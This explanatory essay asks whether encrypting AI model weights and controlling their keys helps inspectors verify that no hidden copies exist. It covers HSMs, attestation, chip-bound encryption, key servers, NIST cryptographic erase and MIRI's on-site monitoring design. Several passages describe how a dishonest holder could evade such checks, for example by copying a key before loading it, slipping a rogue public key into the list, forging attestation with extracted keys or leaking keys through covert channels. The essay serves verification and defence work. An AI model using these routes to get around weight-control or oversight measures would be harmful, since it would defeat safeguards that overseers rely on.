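# Does key custody only move the problem of hidden copies from AI model weights to keys?

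## Why a key is harder to find than a file, and why it may still be easier to account for

Key custody is a proposed way to control copies of an AI model by controlling the short secret key that decrypts it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with readable weights and enough hardware can run the model, and copying the weights is no harder than copying any other large file. Two rival states that agreed to limit powerful AI would each want assurance that the other had kept no copy outside the agreed places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes supervising every running copy of a model as critical to many policy goals but difficult, since it works only if inspectors know of every copy.

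If the weights are encrypted, inspectors can count keys as well as files. An encryption program combines the weights with a content key, a random string usually 256 bits long, to produce a file of about the same size that looks like noise. The same key turns that file back into weights. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so guessing it is hopeless. The security guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* already advises operators to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and performs cryptographic operations with them. Manufacturers build these devices to resist intrusion and show signs of tampering.

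Operators often also encrypt the content key with a second key, called a wrapping key. They can then store the wrapped content key on an ordinary disk beside the encrypted weights. To let a new data centre run the model, an operator only has to re-wrap the 32-byte content key, not re-encrypt a terabyte of weights. But anyone who has the wrapping key and the wrapped content key can recover the content key, so an inspector accounting for the content key also has to list every key that can unwrap it.

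An inspector who cannot take an HSM apart still needs to learn what it is and how its owner has set it up. The usual tool is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. In the RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a design document for internet engineers, an "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" checks that evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. An arms-control inspector would be both the verifier and the relying party.

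File custody means accounting for every copy of the weights. The verifier (the inspector or whoever else must judge whether a hidden copy exists) has to establish that no copy lies outside the declared places. Key custody means accounting for every copy of the content key, so the verifier has to establish that the key exists only inside the declared devices. The holder (the company or state that has the weights or the key) may then store the encrypted weights more freely, in backups, on rented servers or abroad. Key custody still requires some file custody, because a copy of the weights made before they were encrypted can be read without a key.

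### Thirty billion to one

A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, if each parameter is stored in one byte. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so the model is about 30 billion times as large. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles that ratio.

A 32-byte key can be stored without a computer. *Mnemonic code for generating deterministic keys* (Palatinus, Rusnak and colleagues, 2013) sets out BIP-39, a standard for writing down the secrets behind cryptocurrency wallets as words. The procedure takes 256 random bits, appends an 8-bit checksum, and divides the resulting 264 bits into 24 groups of 11. Each group is a number that selects one word from a list of 2,048. The first four letters identify a word, so 96 letters are enough to record the whole secret. Palatinus and colleagues intended the words to be written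 on paper or read out over the telephone. This part of the standard only changes the notation, so it works for any 256-bit key and can be reversed to recover the key. A determined person can memorise 24 words, and a search of a building cannot find a key that is stored only in someone's memory.

The difference in size between a key and a model matters less in a physical search than the ratio suggests. Shops sell fingernail-sized memory cards that hold a terabyte, and an inspector has little hope of finding one in a city either. The difference matters most on a monitored network, where 32 bytes can pass unnoticed far more easily than a terabyte, and when someone tries to memorize the secret, which is possible for a key but not for a model.

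### Copying leaves no trace in the original

Better searching would not solve the problem of hidden copies, for files or for keys, because copying either one means reading its bits and writing them somewhere else, which leaves the original unchanged.

Take any test that a verifier might devise: random questions about the string, a demand for a signed deletion certificate, an order to overwrite the disk while an inspector watches. An honest holder follows the instructions. A dishonest holder writes the string in a notebook beforehand and then follows the same instructions on the same machine. The verifier receives the same answers from both, with the same probabilities, so no rule for judging the answers can pass the honest holder and fail the dishonest one. In terms of Bayes' rule,

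odds of a hidden copy after the test = odds before the test × P(answers | copy) / P(answers | no copy),

and the fraction equals 1. The test leaves the verifier's suspicion where it was.

Cryptographers treat it as settled that someone who holds classical data cannot prove they kept no copy of it. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, give the example of a hosting service that must delete a customer's data but has no classical way to show that it kept no secret backup. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that a deletion certificate for ordinary data shows at most that one copy is gone. Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, conclude that cryptography cannot enforce the data-deletion rules of the European Union and California against a data collector who acts in bad faith. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography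 with Certified Deletion* (2026) and *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) start from the same premise. The known ways around the problem change its conditions. Some use quantum states, which nobody can copy in general. Others use memory-filling proofs, which *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes as a limited remedy that assumes a bound on the holder's memory.

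The argument doesn't depend on length, so it applies to both a terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key. It assumes that the holder could read the string at some point, and it covers only the answers that the holder supplies. Evidence from a camera, a seal, a defector or a reliable record of which machines ever held the string can still change the odds that a hidden copy exists, because copying may leave traces elsewhere. If keys have any advantage over files, it must come from how many people and machines had the chance to copy them and how closely someone else was watching.

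### The thief and the holder

An outsider might steal a copy of the key, or the holder might make a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these two threats. It uses "confidentiality" for the protection of models, data and code against unauthorised access, especially theft, and "international effectiveness" for checks that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance".

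Most of the standard advice on keys is about stopping thieves. RAND, the American research organisation, recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights in a list of security controls, and matches it to threats such as model theft and model extraction. A hardware security module (HSM) is a strong measure against a burglar or a remote hacker, but much less so against its own owner. The owner may have generated the key on a laptop and written it down before loading it into the HSM, which would then work just as if the key had never existed elsewhere. The owner may also have administrator rights that permit a backup. Or the owner may copy the weights without copying the key, by having the HSM decrypt them and saving the output.

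Attestation can narrow these gaps. If the device signs a statement that it generated the key itself and that its settings forbid export, the laptop scenario becomes less plausible. The verifier must then trust the manufacturer, which installed the device's signing key, and the casing that protects it. A state can pressure a manufacturer in its territory, and it can give a laboratory months of unsupervised access to the device. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features inside AI chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that confining weights to one data centre helps verification only if the security holds against insiders from the country that operates it, which may call for international collaboration on security.

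### Relocation, loss or gain

Key custody arguably only moves the problem from the file to the key. An inspector who could not prove that no hidden copy of a file exists cannot prove it for a key either. NIST guidance quoted in CRE's *NIST Releases SP 800-57, Part 1, Rev. 3* compares a key to the combination of a safe. Once an adversary knows the combination, even the strongest safe gives no security. Wrapping the key in another key doesn't remove the problem, because each wrapping key needs custody too. The chain ends at a key inside a physical device, whose security depends on the people who built and configured it.

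Good key management also creates more copies of keys. The NIST draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) treats storage, backup, archiving, recovery, inventory and destruction as separate matters for a key manager to settle. If the only copy of a content key is lost or corrupted, its holder loses the model too, unless a readable copy of the weights survives. Honest holders will therefore want spare copies of the key, and the verifier has to tell declared spares from undeclared ones.

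This argument is correct about what anyone can prove, but it does not show that accounting for copies of a key is as hard in practice as accounting for copies of the weights, since keys may be easier to guard.

Key custody can also make the problem of hidden copies worse. On this view, it gives up the verifier's best tool, the size of the weights. Size is one of the few properties an inspector can exploit without trusting the holder. It allows size-based checks, which work only because the thing to be hidden is large, such as a cap on the data that may leave a data centre. A key is small enough to pass under any cap that still lets the data centre do useful work. Size also affects how many people a holder must involve. Moving a terabyte out of a secured site may take the cooperation of network staff, storage staff and guards, while one person can copy a key by hand. This matters for whistleblower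 programmes because, according to Baker and colleagues, their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

Unrestricted storage of the encrypted weights adds another danger. Bartusek and Khurana point out that nobody can stop a server from keeping a ciphertext forever, and that the server's operator can read it if they get the key years later. Under key custody, there may be hundreds of encrypted copies in places that no inspector ever listed. They are harmless while the key is safe, but a single leak of the key makes them all usable at once.

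The argument that a key is easier to account for starts with how widely the weights are exposed in readable form. Developers typically train a large model on thousands of chips, each of which handles at least part of the weights, and they save intermediate versions along the way. Using the model exposes the weights again. With OpenVINO, a software toolkit for running trained models, an application has to decrypt an encrypted model into memory before loading it, according to the toolkit's documentation. A company that serves a popular model repeats this on many machines that many engineers can access. To rule out a copy, an inspector would have to reconstruct months of activity across all of this equipment.

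A key can have a much shorter history to account for than model weights. An HSM can generate it from an internal source of randomness, with witnesses in the room if the parties want them, use it internally and finally erase it. If the device works as intended, the holder never had the key in readable form, so the impossibility argument's assumption that the holder could have copied it fails. By contrast, the holder has usually had the weights unencrypted before the inspector arrives. The parties can also use threshold sharing, which splits a key so that a set number of shares is needed to use it. If that number is three out of five, a holder who controls two shares cannot decrypt anything alone.

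This argument is strong for weights in storage but weaker for weights in use, because a machine has to decrypt the full terabyte to run the model. Either the HSM decrypts the weights and outputs them in readable form, or it releases the content key to the servers that run the model. A wrapping key can stay inside the device for its whole life, but in both arrangements something worth copying leaves the HSM. The holder can close this gap only if the AI chips themselves resist tampering about as well as an HSM does, which is the idea behind encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them.

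### A key opens nothing by itself

Using a model secretly takes the key, the encrypted weights and hardware to run them, but the dispute so far treats a hidden key as if it were a hidden model. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) offers a comparison with a locked safe. Someone who gives back the safe, and never had it and its key at the same time, has given up the contents, even if they get the key later. Unlike a safe, a file can be handed back while its holder keeps a copy, but the comparison still shows why control of the locked object matters as well as control of the key.

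Hardware is the least dependable of the three obstacles. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that roughly ten chips could hold some of the best models of the time, although serving them efficiently might take about 128. Their example is Meta's Llama 3 model, whose 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, do not fit on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Similarly, holding the weights of a one-terabyte model takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or fewer of the newer chips that have more memory. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips as a separate verification task, and they limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months. A regime designed to detect uses on that scale could easily miss thirteen chips. Scarce hardware would limit how many people could use a hidden model, and how fast, more than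 it would prevent its use.

The encrypted file makes a larger difference. Leaving readable copies aside, the chance of a usable hidden model is

P(key) × P(file | key) × P(hardware | key and file).

If anybody may store the encrypted weights anywhere, the middle term is close to 1 and the verifier has to rely almost entirely on accounting for the key. If the verifier counts the encrypted copies too, the term can fall. Encryption does not shrink the file, so every size-based check that works on readable weights also works on encrypted ones. The loss that critics of key custody fear comes from monitoring the file less closely. A regime can adopt key custody and still monitor the file as closely as before, but it then gives up the convenience that made encryption attractive.

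The chance that someone has both a leaked key and a stray encrypted file depends on the suspect. Suppose the verifier puts the chance of each at 10 per cent. For a thief the two may be nearly independent, since a person who can bribe the keeper of a hardware security module does not gain a way to carry off a terabyte of data, and the joint chance is near 1 per cent. A holder who hides a key on purpose will also have hidden a file for it to open, so the joint chance stays close to 10 per cent. Controlling the encrypted file therefore adds much less protection against the holder, unless inspectors were already counting copies before the holder had any reason to set one aside.

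## Weights encrypted to particular AI chips

One way to tie the key to the hardware is to encrypt the weights to particular chips, so that the content key can be read only inside chips the verifier has already listed. Scher and Thiergart briefly describe the idea in their catalogue of verification mechanisms. Each chip has its own private key, the holder encrypts the weights with the matching public keys, and no other chip can decrypt them. A verifier who tracks the listed chips therefore knows everywhere the model can run.

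Anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. An AI chip's private key sits inside the chip, and the manufacturer signs a certificate vouching for the public key. The chip also needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. A TEE disables debugging tools and can sign a statement identifying the program it is running (an attestation). Nvidia's version, "Confidential Computing", already worked on single H100 chips when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They thought extending it to the many linked chips a large model needs might not be too difficult, but they were unsure how well existing versions would resist a determined attacker.

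### From a new key to a running model

The holder generates a random content key and encrypts the weights with it once. Public-key encryption is too slow for a terabyte of data, and ten thousand separately encrypted copies of a one-terabyte model would fill ten petabytes of storage. The holder therefore uses the chips' public keys only to encrypt, or "wrap", the content key. Ten thousand wrapped keys take up a few megabytes. To run the model, a chip unwraps its copy of the content key with its private key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

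A key server can replace the wrapped copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, sets out how such a server releases a key:

1. The TEE creates a fresh key pair for this one request. It puts the public key into a signed attestation, along with a fingerprint of the program it is running.
2. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
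3. If both are in order, the server encrypts the content key with the fresh public key and sends it back.
4. The TEE decrypts the content key and then the weights.

Someone who records this exchange learns nothing useful, because the fresh private key never leaves the TEE. Alternatively, the server may hold only a wrapping key. In that case, the TEE sends the wrapped content key to the server, which unwraps it before step 3.

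With a key server, access depends on the server's rules rather than on knowing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging each use of the server to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the server offline except when a machine has to load the weights. An inspector could use the log to see each time the content key was sent, provided that the holder cannot edit the log.

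In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside protected hardware, released a design of this kind as an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the model's developer signs a list of conditions, and a "key broker" enforces them. The broker issues a single-use challenge, and the customer's machine returns an attestation tied to that challenge and to the program it has just started. The conditions can require an attestation from the AI chip as well as from the main processor. The broker checks the certificates, whether they have been revoked and whether the evidence is fresh, and withholds the key if anything fails to match. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique adds that the decision to release a key has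 to survive later events such as software updates.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The version that anyone can try runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the software follows the protocol's logic, but not whether any particular chip can keep a key secret.

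### Where the content key is readable

An inspector has to account for every place where someone could have read the content key. Both designs have several.

| Stage | Where the content key is readable | Who could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the key | The memory of the computer that generates it, or the inside of an HSM or TEE | Whoever controls the computer; with a protected device, its maker or whoever configured it |
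| Encrypting the weights | The machine that runs the encryption, next to the readable weights | The machine's administrators, who could just as well copy the weights |
| Wrapping the key to each chip | The machine that does the wrapping | Its operator, or anyone who slips an extra public key onto the list |
| Keeping it on a key server instead | The key server, unless it holds only a wrapping key, which is as good to a thief who has the wrapped content key | The server's administrators, its host, and anyone who can edit the release rules |
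| Releasing it after attestation | The TEE that receives it | Whoever wrote or built the program inside, or anyone who can forge an attestation |
| Decrypting the weights | The AI chip's protected memory and, in some setups, the main processor's | The maker of the hardware, or anyone able to break its protection |

The readable weights left over from training could also be copied. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose either tightening security on the training machines and destroying the readable weights after encryption, or training the model inside a TEE from the start. Destroying the weights helps against theft, but a verifier who suspects the developer would have to trust that the developer had destroyed them. Training inside a TEE could prevent the developer from ever having readable weights to copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this option for models that may need protection even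 from their owner, but their paper does not cover its design.

Both published designs are meant for a model owner who distrusts the company running the hardware. Help Net Security quotes Siddique as saying that OPAQUE's standard "protects the model from the customer". The owner generates the key, writes the conditions and decides who meets them. In an arms-control agreement, the owner is the party being checked, so the verifier would need a say in all three steps.

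When the content key is wrapped to particular chips, a dishonest holder can easily generate a key pair on a laptop and add its public key to the list, where it looks like all the others. A verifier can catch this by checking each public key against the manufacturer's certificates and the inventory of chips. But this check only covers the wrapped keys that the holder discloses. If the content key was ever readable outside protected hardware, the holder can later wrap it for another machine without disclosing it.

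With a key server, the risk depends on where the server runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

- *The cloud provider's own key service.* This is the most convenient choice, but the provider has both physical and network access to it. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can also find the encrypted weights in storage, change one rule and decrypt them.
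- *A machine that belongs to the model's owner.* The cloud provider can no longer change the rules. Against a dishonest owner this is the worst place for the key.
- *Inside the TEE that runs the model.* The TEE generates the key and never lets it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's security levels as effectively requiring this arrangement for models that must withstand state-backed attackers.

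The last arrangement suits a verifier best, but it is hard to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key server has to keep the key in encrypted working memory and run without interruption. A power cut would destroy the key, so an honest holder would want a spare elsewhere.

Even a well-placed key server releases the key to a program that has to decrypt the weights, and whoever builds that program can add a hidden function that sends the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that all parties read the source code, compile it independently and check that the results are identical. The fingerprint in the attestation then shows that the machine is running the version they compared. The server's list of approved programs also has to be kept up to date. If a version with a known flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key through it and exploit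 the flaw.

Security also depends on how the weights reach the AI chip. In the strictest setup, only the AI chip can use the key, and the main processor passes along data that it cannot read. Other setups decrypt the weights in a TEE on the main processor and encrypt them again for the chip, so the verifier must trust two protected areas. If the AI chip has no TEE of its own, the weights travel to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this last arrangement is not completely secure.

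### One chip in ten thousand

A shared content key is only as safe as the weakest chip that can unwrap it. If each of *n* chips has a chance *p* of yielding its key, and the chips fail independently, then all of them hold with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is

P(at least one key extracted) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 10,000 chips independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having its key extracted, the chance of at least one extraction is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. Since every chip unwraps the same content key, one extraction exposes every encrypted copy of the model. Reducing the risk for the whole fleet to 1 per cent would require a chance of about one in a million per chip.

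Random inspection does little to protect a shared content key. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same formula to calculate how many samples an inspector needs. If 300 randomly chosen devices all pass, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of the total are flawed. That is enough to catch widespread cheating, but 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip fleet is 100 chips, and a single compromised chip can expose the key. If only one of the 10,000 chips shows signs of tampering, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it.

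Giving each site its own content key limits the damage from losing a key. Suppose the same 10,000 chips are split evenly among 100 sites, each with its own content key and encrypted copy of the weights. Each site then has about a 1 per cent chance of losing its key. The chance that at least one site loses its key is still 63 per cent, because the total number of chips has not changed. If all sites run the same model, one site's key and encrypted copy are enough to recover it.

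Giving each site its own key reduces the risk if the encrypted files are also under some control. Suppose encrypted copies have leaked from 10 of the 100 sites, for reasons unrelated to the safety of the chips there. If all the sites share one key, a failure in any of the 10,000 chips lets someone decrypt the leaked copies, so the risk stays at 63 per cent. With separate keys, only a failure in one of the 1,000 chips at those 10 sites does so, and the risk falls to about 9.5 per cent. Separate keys also make it possible to trace a recovered key to its site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key.

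The calculation fits a thief who reaches chips more or less at random. It fits a dishonest holder badly, because the holder owns the chips, can choose which one to attack and can ruin several while practising. The risk then depends on whether the holder's best laboratory can open a chip of that type. If it can, a holder with 100 chips is as likely to succeed as one with 10,000. The chips also may not fail independently. A design flaw or a leaked signing key at the manufacturer would affect the whole fleet at once, and separate keys for each site would not help.

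### Keys taken from protected hardware

Scher and Thiergart have the same worry about their own proposal. They think weights encrypted to certain chips are unlikely to stay safe from someone who physically attacks a chip to extract its private key, unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. They discuss remedies such as an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in, and a separate secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a protective casing and handles the encryption. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

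Published attacks have since confirmed the concern. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to the machines, they recovered secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including attestation keys. They also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine the confidential computing features of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this type.

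A stolen attestation key does more harm than one stolen copy of a content key. Someone who has it can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is an approved TEE, and a key server that accepts the signature will send that computer the content key. OPAQUE's standard has the same limit because, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature does not show whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker extracted from the hardware. OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. The key server can refuse a revoked certificate, but the certificate will be revoked only after someone discovers the theft, and a state that had extracted a key would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

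The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, who rent machines in a guarded building from a company with a reputation to protect. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make intrusion by a machine's operator "not an economically or logically viable attack". A state that wants a hidden copy of a powerful model has a much larger budget than the criminals and curious employees this standard is meant to deter, and it controls the building that houses the chips. The protection, like that of an HSM, therefore works much better against remote thieves than against whoever holds the hardware. Baker and colleagues accept that insecure AI chips may need replacing before states can rely on such features, and call for open, heavily vetted designs for confidential computing and tamper-proofing.

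### Keeping even the encrypted weights on site

MIRI's working paper takes the opposite approach. In the system Cankaya proposes, confidential data does not leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. This rule limits what the inspection system may do with the holder's secrets, mainly to stop a foreign verifier from stealing them. The system also monitors what the holder sends out.

Simple devices on the site's network cables compute hashes, or short fingerprints, of all passing traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the holder stores the traffic itself or keeps the means to reproduce it. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the holder has to send the matching data to an isolated room on the same site, where at least three computers repeat the recorded work. The holder, the verifier and a third party each trust a different computer, and a verdict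 leaves the room only if all the computers agree. The work that the system has observed should account for nearly all outgoing traffic, so the holder would have to explain a terabyte of apparent noise leaving the site.

In this design, each side relies on its own computers, and both inspect only simple parts without any logic, such as the glass splitters that duplicate a light signal. The design therefore needs no chip that both sides trust. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on one. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip in ways nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, and three decades of work on nuclear inspections produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond very simple circuits. He also doesn't expect states to trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, let alone the manufacturers' own. Signing keys and tamper-evident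 seals can add protection, but the system never depends on them alone.

Keeping the encrypted file on site also makes an imperfect perimeter much more useful. A dishonest holder might try to smuggle data past the network devices by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it far more achievable to keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model, encrypted or not, would take about 250 years to leak, while a 256-bit content key would take a quarter of a second. A perimeter that limits leaks to this rate can therefore confine the weights but not a key.

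The system requires a good deal of construction and rules out storing encrypted copies elsewhere. Each site needs guards, sensors and its own evaluation room, although Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a way of confining weights to the data centre where they were trained, or to a small number of others, would take one to five years to develop. Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes in the paper, which is a working draft, and engineers have yet to build some parts of the system in the form that a treaty would require.

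He also leaves one exception open. Every evaluation room is another place where the holder's secrets might leak to the verifier, so states might prefer a few shared rooms to one at each site. The holder would then have to send confidential data from its sites to those rooms under a secure transfer protocol. If that protocol relied on ordinary encryption, the inspectors would again have a key to account for.

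## The US rule for erasing data by destroying its key

Under US federal guidance, destroying a key can count as destroying the data it encrypts. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) call this technique cryptographic erase in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Special Publication 800-88 of the standards institute NIST. NIST issued a draft of Revision 2 in July 2025 and the final text, which replaced the 2014 edition, on 26 September. NIST writes the guide for federal agencies, but private companies, including AI developers, may follow it voluntarily.

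Sanitising a disk or other storage device means making its data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. The guide defines three grades. Clearing overwrites the storage a user can reach, which stops simple recovery tools. Purging also prevents recovery by a state-of-the-art laboratory and may leave the device usable. Destroying prevents the same recovery but makes the device unusable, for example by melting or burning it. The guide classes cryptographic erase as purging.

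The technique suits self-encrypting drives, which encrypt all incoming data with their own key. On the owner's command, the drive wipes the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. This takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting a 20-terabyte disk at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours. In cloud storage it may be the only workable method, because customers cannot access the physical disks. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote that with strong encryption, sanitising the data is "reduced to sanitization of the encryption keys". The final text kept this principle, which BitRaser, a seller of data-erasure software, summarises as making data unrecoverable by sanitising the keys.

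A developer that destroys every copy of a content key makes all weights encrypted with it unreadable, including copies whose locations nobody recorded. Shredding disks would miss those copies. Most of NIST's conditions are meant to ensure that the owner overlooks no copy of the key and no readable copy of the data.

### The conditions, and what fails without them

Data has to be encrypted before it is stored. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against cryptographic erase if the owner stored sensitive data first and turned on encryption later without sanitising the device in between, or does not know whether this happened. A drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity may make only 900 available to the user. Flash drives also spread their writes over different memory cells, so the encrypted version of a file may go to one place while the old readable version stays in another,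 where the user's commands cannot reach it. Destroying the key leaves that older version readable. The condition also covers virtual copies of the data.

The owner also has to know where the device stores the key and be able to wipe that exact location. Software that encrypts a whole disk typically keeps its keys in the file system or elsewhere on the same disk, where other programs may be able to read them and old copies may remain. A self-encrypting drive is better in this respect because its controller can directly address the location where the key is stored. For software encryption, the draft recommends adding a second sanitisation method unless the owner is confident that every copy of the key was well protected and has been erased.

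Every copy of the key must be destroyed, which has become harder as keys have moved out of the drive. Under a newer standard called Key Per I/O, the computer can supply a different key for each read or write. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ*, the drive plays no significant role in managing these keys, which can come from many outside sources. NVM Express' *How to use an Encryption Key per IO* (2023) therefore describes erasure as deleting the key from both the key manager and the drive's cache, unless the owner sanitises the whole drive. In *Storage Sanitization*, Suhler, then chair of the engineering body IEEE's working group on storage security, asked "How to prove that all copies of that key have been purged?" but gave no answer. Even an honest owner can miss a copy. With 20 copies of a key and an independent 1 per cent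 chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one survives is about 18 per cent.

According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware group, the rule for drives is that erasing either all copies of the data's key or all copies of a wrapping key that protected it is enough. An owner with wrapped content keys scattered across old backups can therefore destroy every copy of the wrapping key and leave the backups alone, provided no readable content key survives anywhere. Deleting the readable content key is not enough if a wrapped copy and its wrapping key still exist. The final text also covers derivation keys, according to BitRaser. A device calculates other keys from these secrets, so anyone who keeps one may be able to calculate a deleted key again.

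The draft separately warns owners not to trust cryptographic erase on a device that has been backed up or escrowed (a spare key left with a third party) unless they are highly confident about how and where the keys were stored outside it. Yet *SC-12 Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management*, also US government guidance, describes escrow as common practice, because a forgotten passphrase can otherwise mean lost data. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which announces the final text, mentions new advice on when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable.

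Finally, the encryption must be strong enough that no one can read the data without the key. Breaking it takes only as much effort as breaking the weaker of the key and the encryption method. According to BitRaser, the final text requires at least 128 bits of strength. Guessing a key of that strength is impractical, but a faulty random-number generator can leave so few likely keys that an attacker could try them all. Federal agencies must therefore use encryption modules that have passed government validation. An article in Cybersecurity Dive, sponsored by the data-destruction vendor SEM, quotes the final text as warning that cryptographic erase "may not be an acceptable sanitization technique" for sensitive information with a long life, because future computers might break the encryption. SEM stands to gain from this warning, but the risk is real. It probably matters less for model weights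 than for medical records or the names of spies, since newer models tend to overtake old ones within a few years.

*The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 revision of the encryption standard for most self-encrypting drives recommends encrypting at most one tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) with any one key. A trillion-parameter model just fits within that limit at one byte per parameter, but at two bytes, a drive that follows the recommendation needs at least two keys for it.

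### Zeroisation

Deleting a file often removes only the record of where it was stored, which is not enough for a key. Zeroisation overwrites the key's bits inside the device with zeros or other meaningless values so that nobody can retrieve them. The final guide draws on ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic devices, for this step.

According to CHIPS Alliance, cloud providers by default destroy drives that leave their data centres, because they generally don't trust cryptographic erase. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), introducing a project to change this, complained that implementations vary in quality, are tedious to audit, and take "herculean" effort to fix after deployment. Their complaint concerns owners who sincerely want their data gone.

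L.O.C.K. is an open design for the part of a drive that manages keys. Google and Microsoft have committed to it for storage products. Every data key in the drive depends on two other secrets. The drive keeps one in rewritable memory and derives the other from a seed in the chip's fuses, which are bits the chip can change in only one direction. Zeroising either secret makes all the data keys unrecoverable. Only a dedicated hardware block can read the secret derived from the fuses, so even someone who takes the drive apart in a laboratory should not be able to rebuild it. The drive also reports whether it has zeroised its secrets, which gives an outsider something to check.

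L.O.C.K. also weakens the objection about backups. The drive mixes any key supplied from outside with an internal secret before encrypting anything. Once the drive zeroises that secret, a forgotten backup of the outside key cannot decrypt the drive's data. The backup can still decrypt any copy of the weights that someone encrypted elsewhere with the outside key alone.

### An inventory for a deleted model

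An AI developer might announce that it has deleted a model by destroying its content key. To meet NIST's conditions, it would need to list everything someone could use to recover the key or the weights. The verifier could check some things about each item but would have to take others on trust.

| What might survive | What a verifier could check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
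| Content key on key servers and their replicas | Zeroisation on each listed server | That there were no other replicas |
| HSM backups | Serial numbers and device logs; the erasure or destruction of each listed device | That no backup went to an unlisted device, unless the HSM's attested settings always forbade export |
| Wrapped copies of the content key | Destruction of the listed wrapping keys, which makes these copies useless | That nobody wrapped the content key with any other key |
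| Spares in escrow or on paper | The escrow agent's records; destruction of the listed spares | That nobody kept another note or photograph |
| Memory dumps and crash logs | Settings that disable dumps; searches of the listed log stores | That no dump left those stores earlier |
| Weights in the memory of machines running the model | That the listed machines have lost power | That nobody saved the readable weights to disk |
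| Unencrypted checkpoints from training | Sanitisation of the listed training storage | That the list is complete and nobody copied a checkpoint |
| Fine-tuned or compressed versions under other keys | Destruction of the listed keys | That there were no other versions |

Memory dumps are an easily overlooked source of key copies. When a program crashes, it may write the contents of its memory to a file for engineers to study, including any key in use at the time. CHIPS Alliance lists stolen dumps among the attacks that its drives should withstand, and Microsoft once suspected that a dump had exposed one of its signing keys. An operator can limit this part of the inventory by disabling dumps on every machine that handles the key, but dumps written earlier may still contain it.

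A verifier can check the destruction of almost anything on the list, for example by watching a machine crush an HSM. It is much harder to check that the list is complete, though the difficulty varies by row. For the HSM and wrapped-key rows, the verifier can rely less on the developer's word if attestation shows that the content key has never left the listed HSMs in readable form.

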